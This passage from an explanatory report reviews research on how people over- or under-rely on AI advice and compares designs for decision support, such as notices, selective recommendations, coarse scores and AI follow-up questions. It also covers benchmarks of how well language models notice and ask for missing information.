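The crucial case is one in which the AI favours B and her examination favours A. To go against the AI, she needs odds for A of at least 1/0.55 = 1.82, or a probability of 64.5%. The odds are

(0.60 / 0.40) × (0.75 / 0.25) ÷ (a / (1 − a)) = 4.5 ÷ (a / (1 − a))

They fall below 1.82 once the AI's accuracy passes 71.2%. From then on, she follows the AI whatever her examination shows. Just before this point, the formula gives

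0.75 + 0.6 × 0.712 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.288 × 0.75 = 0.77

Just after it, the decisions are only as accurate as the AI, at 71%.

| AI's accuracy | What the doctor does | Accuracy of the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Chooses B only if both signals favour it | 74% |
| 71% | Chooses B only if both signals favour it | 77% |
| 72% | Follows the AI | 72% |
| 75% | Follows the AI | 75% |
| 78% | Follows the AI | 78% |

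The AI's accuracy has to reach 77% before the decisions are as good as they were just below the threshold. With an AI that is right 72% of the time, a doctor who cared only about accuracy would still choose B only when both signals favoured it, and would be right in 77.4% of cases. The doctor in the example does not follow this rule, even though she correctly believes that A has a 64% chance of being better when the AI favours B and her examination favours A.

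The drop depends on the payoffs. If a mistake made alone were no worse for the person than one shared with the AI, and a correct decision made alone were no better than a shared one, the ratio would be 1 and accuracy would not drop abruptly. Lagziel and Tsodikovich cite a study of tennis umpires, which estimated that being overruled by AI places a significant psychological burden on them. This makes the general assumption plausible, but the figure of 0.55 is only an illustration. An organisation could avoid the drop by changing how it assigns blame. Testing the new model on its own would not reveal the problem, because the model is more accurate.

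### People who follow wrong advice

These models assume that the person weighs the advice against her own view, even if imperfectly. In practice, she may never form a view of her own. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but stays in charge of the reasoning.

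Across three experiments, 1,372 participants answered 9,593 questions from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot and were free to ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give correct answers to some questions and wrong answers to others. In the first experiment, participants with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than those working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

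A 15-point fall means that at least 15 of every 100 answers were wrong with the chatbot but would have been right without it. The number could be higher, because faulty advice may have helped a few people by accident. The fall also does not show how many participants had the correct answer before they asked, so it is not a direct measure of counterfactual harm.

Using the chatbot made people more confident, even after it had led them to wrong answers. The pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when people were paid for correct answers and given feedback after each one. People were more likely to surrender if they trusted AI more, or if they scored lower on fluid intelligence or on enjoyment of effortful thinking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people can mistake fluent, personal language for expertise, but notes that Shaw and Nave did not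 test whether human-like cues caused the surrender.

If the gains and losses stayed the same, the chatbot would improve average accuracy on this test as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time, because 25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625. Current systems would presumably do far better than that. Surrender is more worrying when the AI lacks a fact it needs, because its answer can then be wrong however well it reasons. The experiments did not test this, because the questions contained everything needed to answer them.

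A recommendation may also stop people from noticing that they need more information. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this reluctance occurs even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. A doctor who admits that she doesn't know often goes on to ask the patient another question. Over time, following advice may weaken her ability to judge without it. Shaw and Nave cite research on AI-assisted endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to the software became worse at diagnosis when they worked alone.

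Amin and colleagues review earlier experiments that found over-reliance hard to reduce. In a 2019 study by Bansal and others, updates that made an AI more accurate could make the team perform worse, because people relied on it too much. In later experiments, explanations did not appear to reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it, so researchers tried interventions that push people to think before they accept an answer. But the review also lists improvements in medical imaging, image classification and, more recently, customer support.

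### People who ignore good advice

In other experiments, people made too little use of an AI that was better than they were. In Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 participants each looked at 160 photographs and estimated the probability that the person shown was over 21. An AI then gave one of two recommendations, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. Half of them learned nothing about the AI's reliability, while the others learned how often it was right overall and separately for people over and under 21.

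An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. By this measure, participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% afterwards, while the AI was right 76.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points, but it would have risen by 14.5 if they had followed every recommendation. Even after seeing the advice, 91% of participants were less accurate than the AI.

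Participants who had been surer of their initial answer changed their estimates more when the AI disagreed. Those who initially put the probability of "over 21" at 10% or less raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 31.8%. Those who started between 40% and 50% raised theirs by only about 8 points after the same recommendation.

This is roughly the reverse of what Bayes' rule would imply if the AI's mistakes were unrelated to the participants' own. The AI gave the "over 21" recommendation for 83% of the people who were over 21 and about 30% of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. A participant with good reason to put the chance that someone was over 21 at 2.5% should therefore raise it only to about 7%, while one who started at 45% should raise it to about 69%. The comparison is rough because the AI and the participants judged the same photographs, so their mistakes may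 be related. Participants who felt certain may also have been right to change their estimates a lot, given how often people were wrong. But a doctor who is certain because she knows about the drug has a better reason for her confidence, and if she changed her estimate as much as they did, she would give the AI's recommendation too much weight.

The experiment also casts doubt on how general correlation neglect is. On average, participants who already gave a probability above 62% that the person was over 21 did not change it when the AI agreed. Someone who counted the AI as an independent source would have become more confident, moving from 70% to about 87%, for example. The bare wording of the recommendations, which included no probability, may partly explain this result.

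Telling participants how reliable the AI was did not significantly change their final accuracy. At the end, those who had been told it was right about 76% of the time still estimated its accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 67% among those who had not been told. Designers should therefore not expect that stating an AI's overall accuracy will correct how people use its advice.

Professionals can underuse advice too. Kovach and colleagues recount that the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own opinion. This may have limited the harm from their correlation neglect, since double counting does less damage when the information counted twice gets little weight. In Lagziel and Tsodikovich's model, a person who becomes slightly more skilled may also stop listening to the AI if being right alone is attractive enough.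 In one of their examples, the AI is right 80% of the time, and the accuracy of decisions falls from 81% to 75% when the person's own accuracy passes 75%.

### Which error matters more

People mostly relied too much on AI when they could ask a chatbot for a finished answer to a puzzle. They more often relied too little on it when they formed their own judgement and received a separate prediction. The bail judges fit this second pattern, since most did worse than the algorithm they were free to follow. Committing to an estimate first may have kept the participants who judged photographs from simply adopting the AI's answer, but the experiments also differed in their tasks and the kind of AI used, so we cannot be sure that this was the reason.

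In theory, people follow advice too often when they could be blamed for a mistake made by going against it. This effect probably varies a good deal between workplaces, and it evidently did not stop the bail judges from making harmful overrides.

Over-reliance is the more damaging error when the person knows something important that the AI does not, and under-reliance is more damaging in all other cases. In the worked example, a doctor who ignores the drug makes 80 fewer correct choices per 1,000 patients. If she overrides the model without good reason for a quarter of the patients who are not on the drug, she makes 170 fewer. A hospital could therefore improve the results of a doctor who does this by discouraging all overrides, but it would lose the benefit of what she knows about the 160 patients for whom the model's advice is usually wrong.

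## Choosing between one-way advice and a conversation

A conversation takes up the doctor's time, and the system has to interpret what she tells it and have data on what that implies. It is worth building only if it does better than easier changes to one-way advice, which may also preserve her knowledge. A hospital can tell her what the model leaves out, recommend a treatment only for some patients, show a few facts from the record instead of a recommendation, or replace the exact probability with a broad category.

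### Telling people what the model cannot see

The simplest change is a line under the recommendation saying that the model has no information about recently started drugs. People often don't know what information a model has. Holstein and colleagues cite interviews in which staff at a child-welfare hotline were unsure what their model had access to and wanted the software to show them.

In a 2022 experiment, Holstein and colleagues tested such notices with 664 people who predicted house prices. For each house, participants saw eight features and the price predicted by a simple regression model. The model used only five of the features and lacked the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials and finish. Participants practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each one, and then predicted the prices of 12 more without feedback. One group received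 no notice. Another read a notice about the three missing features before practising. The rest read the same notice and also saw a reminder, with the missing features highlighted, for every house.

The repeated reminders changed how people combined the information. Holstein and colleagues measured how well a formula using only the model's price and the three missing features reproduced participants' predictions. With repeated reminders, the formula's mean squared error fell to almost half. The change came entirely from people with more experience of browsing homes, some of whom otherwise ignored the model. One participant who saw the reminders described starting from the model's price, assuming it reflected average bathrooms and materials, then adjusting for the actual ones.

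But the predictions did not become reliably more accurate. On average, participants came closer to the true price than the model did, by $17,466 without a notice, $15,560 with the single notice and $20,226 with repeated reminders. Neither result with a notice differed significantly from the result without one. Among less experienced participants, the single notice slightly increased errors, though this effect was barely significant. The notice may have made them distrust the model without showing them how to correct it.

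The notices in this experiment may have given participants little information they didn't already have. Participants could easily scan eight features, and they had learned in the practice round which ones mattered. Across all groups, 80% mentioned at least one of the missing features when they described how they had made their predictions. Hotline staff have hundreds of features to consider and get no immediate feedback, so a notice might help them more. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* cites some more recent support for notices, a 2025 study by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong which found that transparency about an algorithm's features reduced a bias in how people with private information weighed its advice.

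A notice can also draw attention to a fact that adds little. The type of heating predicts house prices well by itself, but including it raised the model's accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, because the other features already reflected most of its effect. Someone who adjusts the model's prediction for heating may count the same evidence twice. Designers often cannot check for this, because the feature the model lacks is missing from their data too.

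Even a well-chosen notice does not show the doctor how much the fact matters. If she underestimates the drug's effect, she may consider it and still choose A. A hospital with good data could also print the figures: 80% for A, or 25% if the patient has recently started the drug. For a single fact, this is nearly as useful as a conversation. But ten yes-or-no facts would require figures for 1,024 combinations, and the hospital cannot print figures for facts that nobody has thought of.

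### Recommending only in selected cases

A system can sometimes withhold its recommendation and let the person decide alone. This can help when going against a recommendation has a downside for her, but McLaughlin and Spiess show that choosing recommendations to fit what people already know can help more generally. They tested this in an online hiring game with 1,083 participants.

Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants, and their chance of a $2 bonus depended on deciding correctly. Whether an applicant was good depended on the role and on one of five personality types. Participants saw only the role, and the algorithm had only the personality type. Everyone could consult a chart of the whole pool and an explanation of the algorithm they were using. The published figures fit a pool in which each personality type has two applicants for engineering, two for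 sales and one for communications.

| Personality type | Engineering | Sales | Communications | "Predictive" algorithm | "Complementary" algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Bad | Bad | Don't hire | Don't hire |
| B | Good | Good | Bad | Hire | Hire |
| C | Good | Good | Bad | Hire | Hire |
| D | Good | Good | Good | Hire | Hire |
| E | Good | Bad | Good | Hire | Don't hire |

A person who knows only the role can make the right decision for 76% of applicants by hiring everyone for engineering and sales and nobody for communications. The predictive algorithm gives the best possible advice based on personality type alone, and a person who always follows it is also right for 76% of applicants.

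The complementary algorithm differs only for type E applicants, whom it classifies as bad. Three of the five are good, so this advice is usually wrong, and someone who always followed the algorithm would be right only 72% of the time. But two of those three are engineers, whom participants already know to be good. Two of the other three type E applicants are bad, so the advice is useful for the applicants participants are unsure about.

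Participants were right 69.5% of the time without recommendations, 76.2% with the predictive algorithm, and 81.6% with the complementary one. The complementary algorithm was less accurate by itself but led to better decisions because participants often overrode it for engineers.

McLaughlin and Spiess also tested two algorithms that gave no recommendation for types B and C. For the other types, the first gave the predictive advice and the second gave the complementary advice. Participants who used the first were right 78.8% of the time. A perfectly rational person would have done best with the second, making one mistake in 25 decisions, but participants who used it were right only 80.1% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result for the simpler complementary algorithm. Complexity may have limited their performance. Of the 961 participants who received recommendations,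 376 gave a wrong answer to at least one question about how their algorithm worked.

Three of the four algorithms therefore achieved complementarity with one-way advice, and any conversation has to improve on that. However, the designers knew exactly what participants could see and that every engineer was good, while a hospital rarely knows this much about its doctors.

For such cases, McLaughlin and Spiess propose a rule that learns from people's past mistakes. It needs records of decisions that people made without advice, and of how each option would have turned out. Within each group of cases that look the same to the algorithm, the system recommends A if changing people's B choices to A would have improved the results on average, and B if changing their A choices to B would have. If neither change would have helped, it makes no recommendation. They prove that this rule gives the best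 guaranteed result if people are at least as likely to follow a recommendation when they would have been wrong without it as when they would have been right, and if their decisions do not get worse when the system makes no recommendation.

In the two-treatment example with 1,000 patients, the rule's result depends on the doctor. If she uses her knowledge of the drug correctly, the system makes no recommendation, because reversing either her choices of A or her choices of B would do harm. The doctor who is right for only 710 patients chooses B 370 times and is wrong 230 of those times, so the system recommends A. If she always follows the recommendation, she will be right for 800 patients. If she follows it for everyone except the patients on the drug, she will be right for 880. But if she follows it only for the patients on the drug, she will be right for 630. The proof assumes that this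 kind of response does not happen.

Hospitals seldom know how a patient would have done on the other treatment. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest instead assigning several recommendation rules at random and keeping whichever works best for each group of cases. This assumes that people respond to a given recommendation in the same way whichever rule produced it. That assumption is doubtful, because Noti and Chen, whom they also cite, found that withholding some advice made people rely more on the advice they did receive.

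Selective recommendations can let a doctor use what she knows, but they cannot correct her when she misjudges the drug. The system must also handle all patients with the same record the same way, and it learns nothing about the drug from withholding a recommendation.

### Highlighting facts in place of a verdict

A system can also pick out the few facts in a long record that matter most and leave the conclusion to the doctor. She can check each fact and combine it with what she knows. If she sees the blood test itself rather than a probability based on it, she should also find it easier to avoid counting the test twice.

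*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting* models an algorithm that reads every feature of a case but can show only a limited number, chosen separately for each case. The results depend on how people interpret the selection. Suppose a patient has had two tests, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The software shows the first result if the two agree and the second if they differ. A reader who knows this rule, whom the paper calls sophisticated, can infer from a positive second test that the first was negative. A naive reader takes the positive result at face value and learns nothing about the other test.

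Designers usually cannot tell what else a reader knows. The paper proves that, for a sophisticated reader, the safe choice is to design for someone with no private information. Extra information cannot make a sophisticated reader less accurate on average, so any selection has its largest error when the reader knows nothing else. The selection that is best for that reader therefore has the smallest possible worst-case error.

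The safe choice may still not be best for a particular doctor. A kidney value that matters only for patients on the drug would be worth showing to a doctor who knows about the drug, but this design might leave it out because other readers could not use it.

The guarantee also fails for naive readers, who ignore what the selection itself reveals, so private information does not necessarily improve their estimates. This limits the guarantee's practical use, because the paper recommends designing for naive readers. A selection meant for sophisticated readers can badly mislead naive ones, and finding the best selection for sophisticated readers is NP-hard even if the algorithm shows only one feature, which means no known method is fast enough for all large problems.

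The paper illustrates the approach with a simulation based on 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis area. A simulated naive reader estimated each home's characteristics and market value from the features the algorithm showed. The error was scaled to equal 1 when the algorithm showed nothing. Showing the same ten features for every home reduced the error to 0.39. Choosing up to ten features separately for each home reduced it to 0.16, which was lower than the 0.24 from showing all 43.

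This comparison makes highlighting look too good, though, because the algorithm had each home's market value and picked features that moved the reader's estimates towards it. A hospital's model doesn't have the right answer about which treatment is better, so it could not guide a doctor in this way. Highlighting also leaves the doctor to judge what the facts imply together, which may be what the model does best.

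### Giving a coarser score

Another option is to report the model's conclusion less precisely. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) studies messages that state only whether a risk score is above or below a threshold. This removes information, but it can help people who misuse the exact score. Suppose a loan officer gives an AI's estimates too little weight and rejects an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying, although approval would be the better decision. If the AI reports only that the chance is above 50%, the officer can't tell this applicant from much safer ones and may approve the loan.

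Dreyfuss and Hoong show that if the designer does not know what the person has observed, the best single threshold is roughly the point where someone relying only on the AI would change the decision. This approximation is less accurate if the people who follow the message differ greatly from those who don't.

An experiment tested this with 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors, who judged simplified versions of real applications and earned $0.10 for each correct decision. Some participants had no AI advice, and others saw the AI's exact score. The rest learned only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. The 50% threshold, which the theory favoured, gave the best results. Accuracy was 6 percentage points higher than without AI and 4 points higher than with the exact score. Decisions were also about 7% faster than with the exact score.

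The experiment does not show how coarsening affects private information, because the specialists had no useful information beyond the AI's. Their best policy was therefore to follow the AI every time. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that the 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap to ideal decisions, which implies that the specialists were still about 6 points less accurate than full automation.

The benefit may not extend to other tasks either. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that Agarwal and colleagues found that coarser information didn't help in their fact-checking experiment, where people also gave the AI too little weight. Those participants were laypeople, and the coarse version gave them the average score for each range instead of a yes-or-no message. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

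Coarsening can remove a figure that a doctor with private information needs. If the drug always divides the odds of A by 12, she should switch to B when the model's probability for A is below 12/13, or about 92%, and keep A when it is higher. At 95%, the drug lowers the probability only to 61%. If the message is only "above 50%", she can't tell whether the model's figure was 95% or 80%. Adding a category for probabilities above 92% would fix this, but the designer would have to know about the drug in advance.

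### Asking for the person's judgement first

The system can take a small step towards a conversation by asking the doctor for her decision before showing her the model's recommendation. The advice then cannot influence her first answer, and the system can ask for a reason whenever the two disagree. A doctor who correctly uses her knowledge of the drug disagrees with the model on 160 of the 1,000 patients. If each explanation takes two minutes, asking only about these patients takes a little over 5 hours, compared with 33 hours for asking about everyone.

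This saves time, but it misses facts the doctor has not discovered. If she never asks about new drugs, she will choose A, the model will agree, and nobody will mention the drug.

Committing to an answer first can also make people too reluctant to change their minds. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first did not make them slower.

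The participants who estimated people's ages from photographs also gave their own estimates first, and they relied too little on an AI that was more accurate than they were. Asking for the person's judgement first therefore makes most sense where an audit has shown that people have information the model lacks. In other cases, it may mainly make people more likely to keep their mistaken answers.

### Discussing the decision point by point

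Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a fuller exchange in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*. Their "deliberative AI" asks for the person's opinion on each dimension of the decision and compares it with the AI's. The two then discuss their differences, and both can update their views. A language model conducts the discussion, and a separate model built for the task makes the predictions.

In an exploratory study of graduate admissions decisions, people who used the deliberative AI relied on it more appropriately and performed better than people who used conventional assistants that explain their recommendations. This result is encouraging, but it does not show whether discussion would also do better than a notice or a selective recommendation, which take much less time. Ma and colleagues first released the work in 2024, so newer language models might give different results.

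Discussing a case point by point can help locate a disagreement. A doctor and a model may agree on what the blood test, the patient's age and his other illnesses imply, and still favour different treatments. This suggests that one of them is relying on something else. But if the discussion covers only the model's inputs, the doctor can't bring up a drug that the model doesn't know about. The designer should therefore include an open question about anything else that matters.

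Discussion can also do harm when the doctor's knowledge is hard to express. Holstein and colleagues cite research in which asking people to spell out complex judgements led them to use criteria that were easier to communicate but less reliable. A doctor who has noticed a patient's reaction to touch might abandon a sound impression because she can't defend it. She may do better to give only her overall judgement.

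### Matching the design to the task

None of the experiments above compared all of the designs, so the suggestions in the following table rest partly on reasoning.

| Time per case | How often private facts matter | Can the person put them into words? | Design to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Often, and the designer can list them | Yes | A notice of what the model lacks, with a revised probability for each answer |
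| Seconds | Mainly in certain groups of cases | Not necessarily | Recommendations only where people's past decisions were poor |
| Seconds | Almost never | Does not matter | A coarser score, or automation |
| A few minutes | Often | No | Highlighted facts, or the person's overall judgement before the model's |
| A few minutes | Rarely, and nobody can list them in advance | Yes | The person's decision first, then a conversation if the two disagree |

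## Asking the person for the missing information

The doctor can tell the model about the new drug only if it occurs to her to mention it. People often leave out important facts because they don't know which facts are important. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 16 undergraduates the facts of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each. The students then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, taking the plaintiff's side and asking whether the claims would succeed. Law students included 86.6% of the details that experts had marked as key to the dispute, while the other students included 68.1%. Both groups wrote about the same amount, so the difference came from what they chose to include or managed to remember.

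A doctor has more relevant training than those students, but she may still assume that the drug is already in the record, or that it makes no difference to the model. Telling the model also takes effort. In the Saudi hospital audit, staff hardly ever typed an explanation when they overrode an alert. An adviser that waits for people to volunteer information will miss much of it.

### What people left out when they consulted a chatbot

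*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario. Participants read up to two scenarios each, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Some had to consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

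The models did well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the full text of a scenario, but less well when a participant described it to them.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

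Participants did even worse, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases with each model and choosing the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

On average, the models' success rate at naming conditions fell from about 95% to 69% when they had to rely on what participants told them. The success rate of the participants' final answers was at least another 34 points lower.

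Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to explain the first loss. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answer could be. The models also misinterpreted some messages. Two of them focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

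The second loss happened because participants couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly better, with 38.7% of the conditions on them correct.

The same models did much better with the full text, so a lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem in these conversations. Newer models know more medicine than those in the study, which took place in late 2024, but that alone may not fix the problem. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important, and suggest that AI systems for patients will need similar skills.

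### What a question is worth

An adviser cannot ask about everything, so it needs a way to compare questions. The value of information is the expected improvement in the decision from learning the answer before deciding. If all mistakes are equally bad, it can be calculated by adding up the following product for every possible answer:

chance of the answer × (accuracy of the best choice given the answer − accuracy of the original choice given the answer)

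In the two-treatment example, the original choice is A, which is right for 80% of patients. If the system asks about the drug, there is a 16% chance that the answer is yes. If it is yes, the best choice is B, which is right 75% of the time, compared with 25% for A. This adds 0.16 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.08 to the expected accuracy. If the answer is no, A remains the best choice, so asking adds nothing. The question therefore raises accuracy by eight percentage points, from 80% to 88%.

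The answer can improve the model's own advice by at most eight points. The gain is smaller if some patients answer wrongly, and the question adds nothing if the doctor would have chosen B for patients on the drug anyway.

A question also has no value under the formula if no answer would change the choice, because the difference in brackets is then always zero. Suppose the system could also ask whether the patient has had the illness before and whether the pain wakes him at night. The table below compares the three questions, using invented figures for the two new ones.

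| Question | "Yes" among patients who do better on A | "Yes" among patients who do better on B | Chance that A is better after "yes" | Chance that A is better after "no" | Information gained | Accuracy gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started the drug? | 5% | 60% | 25% | 90% | 0.21 bits | 8 points |
| Had the illness before? | 40% | 80% | 67% | 92% | 0.08 bits | 0 |
| Pain at night? | 30% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 0.28 bits | 0 |

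The question about pain at night reduces uncertainty the most, since a "no" makes it certain that A is better. But A is still the best choice after a "yes", so the answer cannot improve the decision.

The "information gained" column shows the expected reduction in uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, use this measure to choose questions in a version of the game Battleship. On each turn, a player either fires at a tile or puts a yes-or-no question to a partner who can see the hidden ships. Their method picks the question with the highest expected information gain, then asks it only if

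γ × chance of a hit after asking > chance of a hit now

where γ is a number up to 1 that makes waiting less attractive. They set it to 0.95.

If the system followed this method for treatments A and B, it would pick the question about pain at night. It would then recommend A without asking anything, because 0.95 × 0.80 is less than 0.80. If it considered the drug question instead, it would ask, because 0.95 × 0.88 = 0.836, which is more than 0.80. Information gain works well for choosing questions in Battleship, where a player has many shots left and most knowledge about the board will help with one of them. For a single choice between two treatments, the system should rank questions by how much they improve the choice.

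Looking only one question ahead can also be a mistake. The last two questions in the table can change the choice only if both are asked. If their answers are independent among patients who do better on A, and also among those who do better on B, then 256 of the 1,000 patients would answer yes to both, and A is better for only 96 of them. Choosing B for these 256 patients would raise overall accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. A system that could not ask about the drug and looked only one question ahead would miss this gain.

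### A procedure for choosing questions

These calculations suggest the following procedure.

1. Ask about anything that rules out an option or makes one kind of mistake much worse than the other. The answer determines how probable it must be that A is better before A is the right choice.
2. List the facts that could move the probability past that threshold, alone or in combination.
3. For each question, estimate how often the answer would change the choice and how much better the new choice would be. Subtract the cost of asking.
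4. Ask the best question, update the probability, and rank the remaining questions again.
5. Stop when no question or short series of questions is worth its cost. Then give the recommendation and name any unasked fact that would still change it.

The AI should ask about preferences first because they affect which facts matter. Suppose a patient considers wrongly receiving treatment A three times as bad as wrongly receiving treatment B. The AI should then recommend A only if the probability that A is the right treatment is above 75%. It should also ask whether he has had the illness before, because a "yes" would lower that probability to 67%, which is below the threshold.

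If both mistakes are equally bad, the system first asks whether the patient has taken the drug. For the 840 who haven't, no answers to the other two questions could change the choice, so it recommends A and stops. It asks the 160 who have about pain at night, then recommends A to the 28 who answer no and B to the other 132. This second question raises accuracy among the 160 from 75% to 92.5%, which brings overall accuracy to 90.8%. The system asks an average of 1.16 questions per patient.

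Estimating the figures is the hardest step, because a hospital's data often don't include the missing fact. Doctors' notes about past overrides, clinical guidelines and the doctors themselves can provide candidates for the missing fact and rough numbers, which may be enough to decide whether to ask. If only 30% of the patients who do better on B had started the drug, instead of 60%, the question would still be worth two points.

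Decisive but rare facts need a different kind of question. If the drug were a tenth as common in both groups, it would be equally strong evidence, but asking about it would add only 0.8 points. A hospital cannot ask about each of dozens of such facts. It could ask an open question, such as whether anything has changed since the last visit, but then the patient has to recognise what matters. Asking whether he has started any new medicine, including anything bought without a prescription, covers many drugs without requiring him to know which ones are important.

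### How well language models ask

MediQ (Li and others, 2024) is a benchmark that gives a model incomplete information about a patient and lets it ask for more. Yang and Wu (2026) recount in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* that directly prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. A good MediQ score doesn't necessarily mean that a model asks good questions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that a 30-billion-parameter model got roughly 60–70% of the cases right from the initial information alone.

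Newer tests help separate three failures: not noticing that something is missing, asking a poor question, and not using the answer. In all the tests of models described below, software answers the models' questions, which may make the models look better than they would with real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did.

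#### Not noticing a gap

Models can usually recognise that information is missing if somebody asks them. Huang and colleagues built 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge, most of which lacked a known number of necessary facts. They tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and several open-weight models. When asked how many facts a logic problem lacked, the models wrongly answered "none" for only 0.6% of the problems. They were much worse at judging how many facts were missing. When two were missing, the models underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it.

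Without such a prompt, models tend to answer straight away. Zhang and colleagues gave three advanced models legal questions that lacked essential details. Their replies mentioned the missing details in only 4.2% to 7.3% of cases, and predicted the verdict outright in 34.4% to 41.3%.

Models instructed to ask for missing facts do not always recognize when facts are missing. For their main benchmark, Zhang and colleagues took 432 Chinese civil judgments and wrote two versions of a consultation for each, one complete and one without the decisive facts. They instructed ten models to predict the verdict if the facts were clear and otherwise to ask. Claude Opus 5 was best at telling the two versions apart, with a macro-F1 score of 0.72. This score averages performance on both versions; 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.71 and 0.70.

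A model can also ask for more information when it already has all the available evidence. Yang and Wu created 200 cases from 50 synthetic patients by revealing a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the evidence about each. A model could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician, and it was not told how much evidence remained. In 137 cases, at least two of the three models chose different actions. With all the evidence revealed, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more half the time, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The settings differed between models because GPT-5.6 Terra ran with its reasoning switched off.

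Letting a model ask for missing information does not guarantee better decisions. When Qwen could only diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct diagnoses in 200 cases. When it could also ask, it made 78, and the number of wrong diagnoses hardly changed.

#### Asking a poor question

A model that detects missing information may still fail to identify what to ask for. In Huang and colleagues' logic problems, no model picked out exactly the right facts more than 40% of the time when two were missing, or 20% when three were. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only modestly.

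A bad first question did little harm if the model kept looking. Most models eventually gathered enough information almost as often when only their second question asked for a necessary fact as when their first question did, and the difference was at most five percentage points for 12 of 14 models. The more facts were missing, the more closely success was linked to the number of turns a model took. Models often stopped too early.

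The order of questions can also matter. In problems based on clinical guidelines, one answer often determines what to ask next. For example, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic affects which examination the patient needs. Models that asked in the wrong order gave fewer correct answers, even when they collected every necessary fact.

The legal benchmark confirms that noticing missing information and asking for it are different skills. Zhang and colleagues required the models to ask about each incomplete consultation, allowing two attempts. Claude Opus 5 again did best, but in about 26% of cases neither attempt produced a relevant question that the facts of the case could answer. LegalOne-8B, a small model specialised in Chinese law, was better at noticing gaps than all five open-weight general models, but worse than most general models at asking about them. For Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol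 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, questions about disputed amounts of money were least successful, perhaps because the relevant figures are scattered across many details.

Yang and Wu checked whether Qwen's questions were better than chance by comparing each fact it requested with one drawn at random from the same patient's hidden evidence. Qwen diagnosed 43.8% of cases correctly with the fact it requested and 38.1% with the random one, a difference that was not statistically significant. There were only 105 comparisons, and the two facts were the same in 24 of them, so the test could have missed a modest advantage.

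Some questions are useless because the model could already work out the answer. In Battleship, 18.5% of the questions from the small model Llama 4 Scout and 14.6% of those from GPT-4o had no expected information gain. Grand and colleagues cut these shares to 0.2% and 1.2% by having the language model propose several questions and calculating the expected gain from each. To do this, they translated every question into a short program and ran it on a sample of possible boards. A medical adviser could likewise use a language model to suggest questions and a statistical model to estimate their value, but it would need a realistic model of patients instead of a set of possible boards.

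#### Not using the answer

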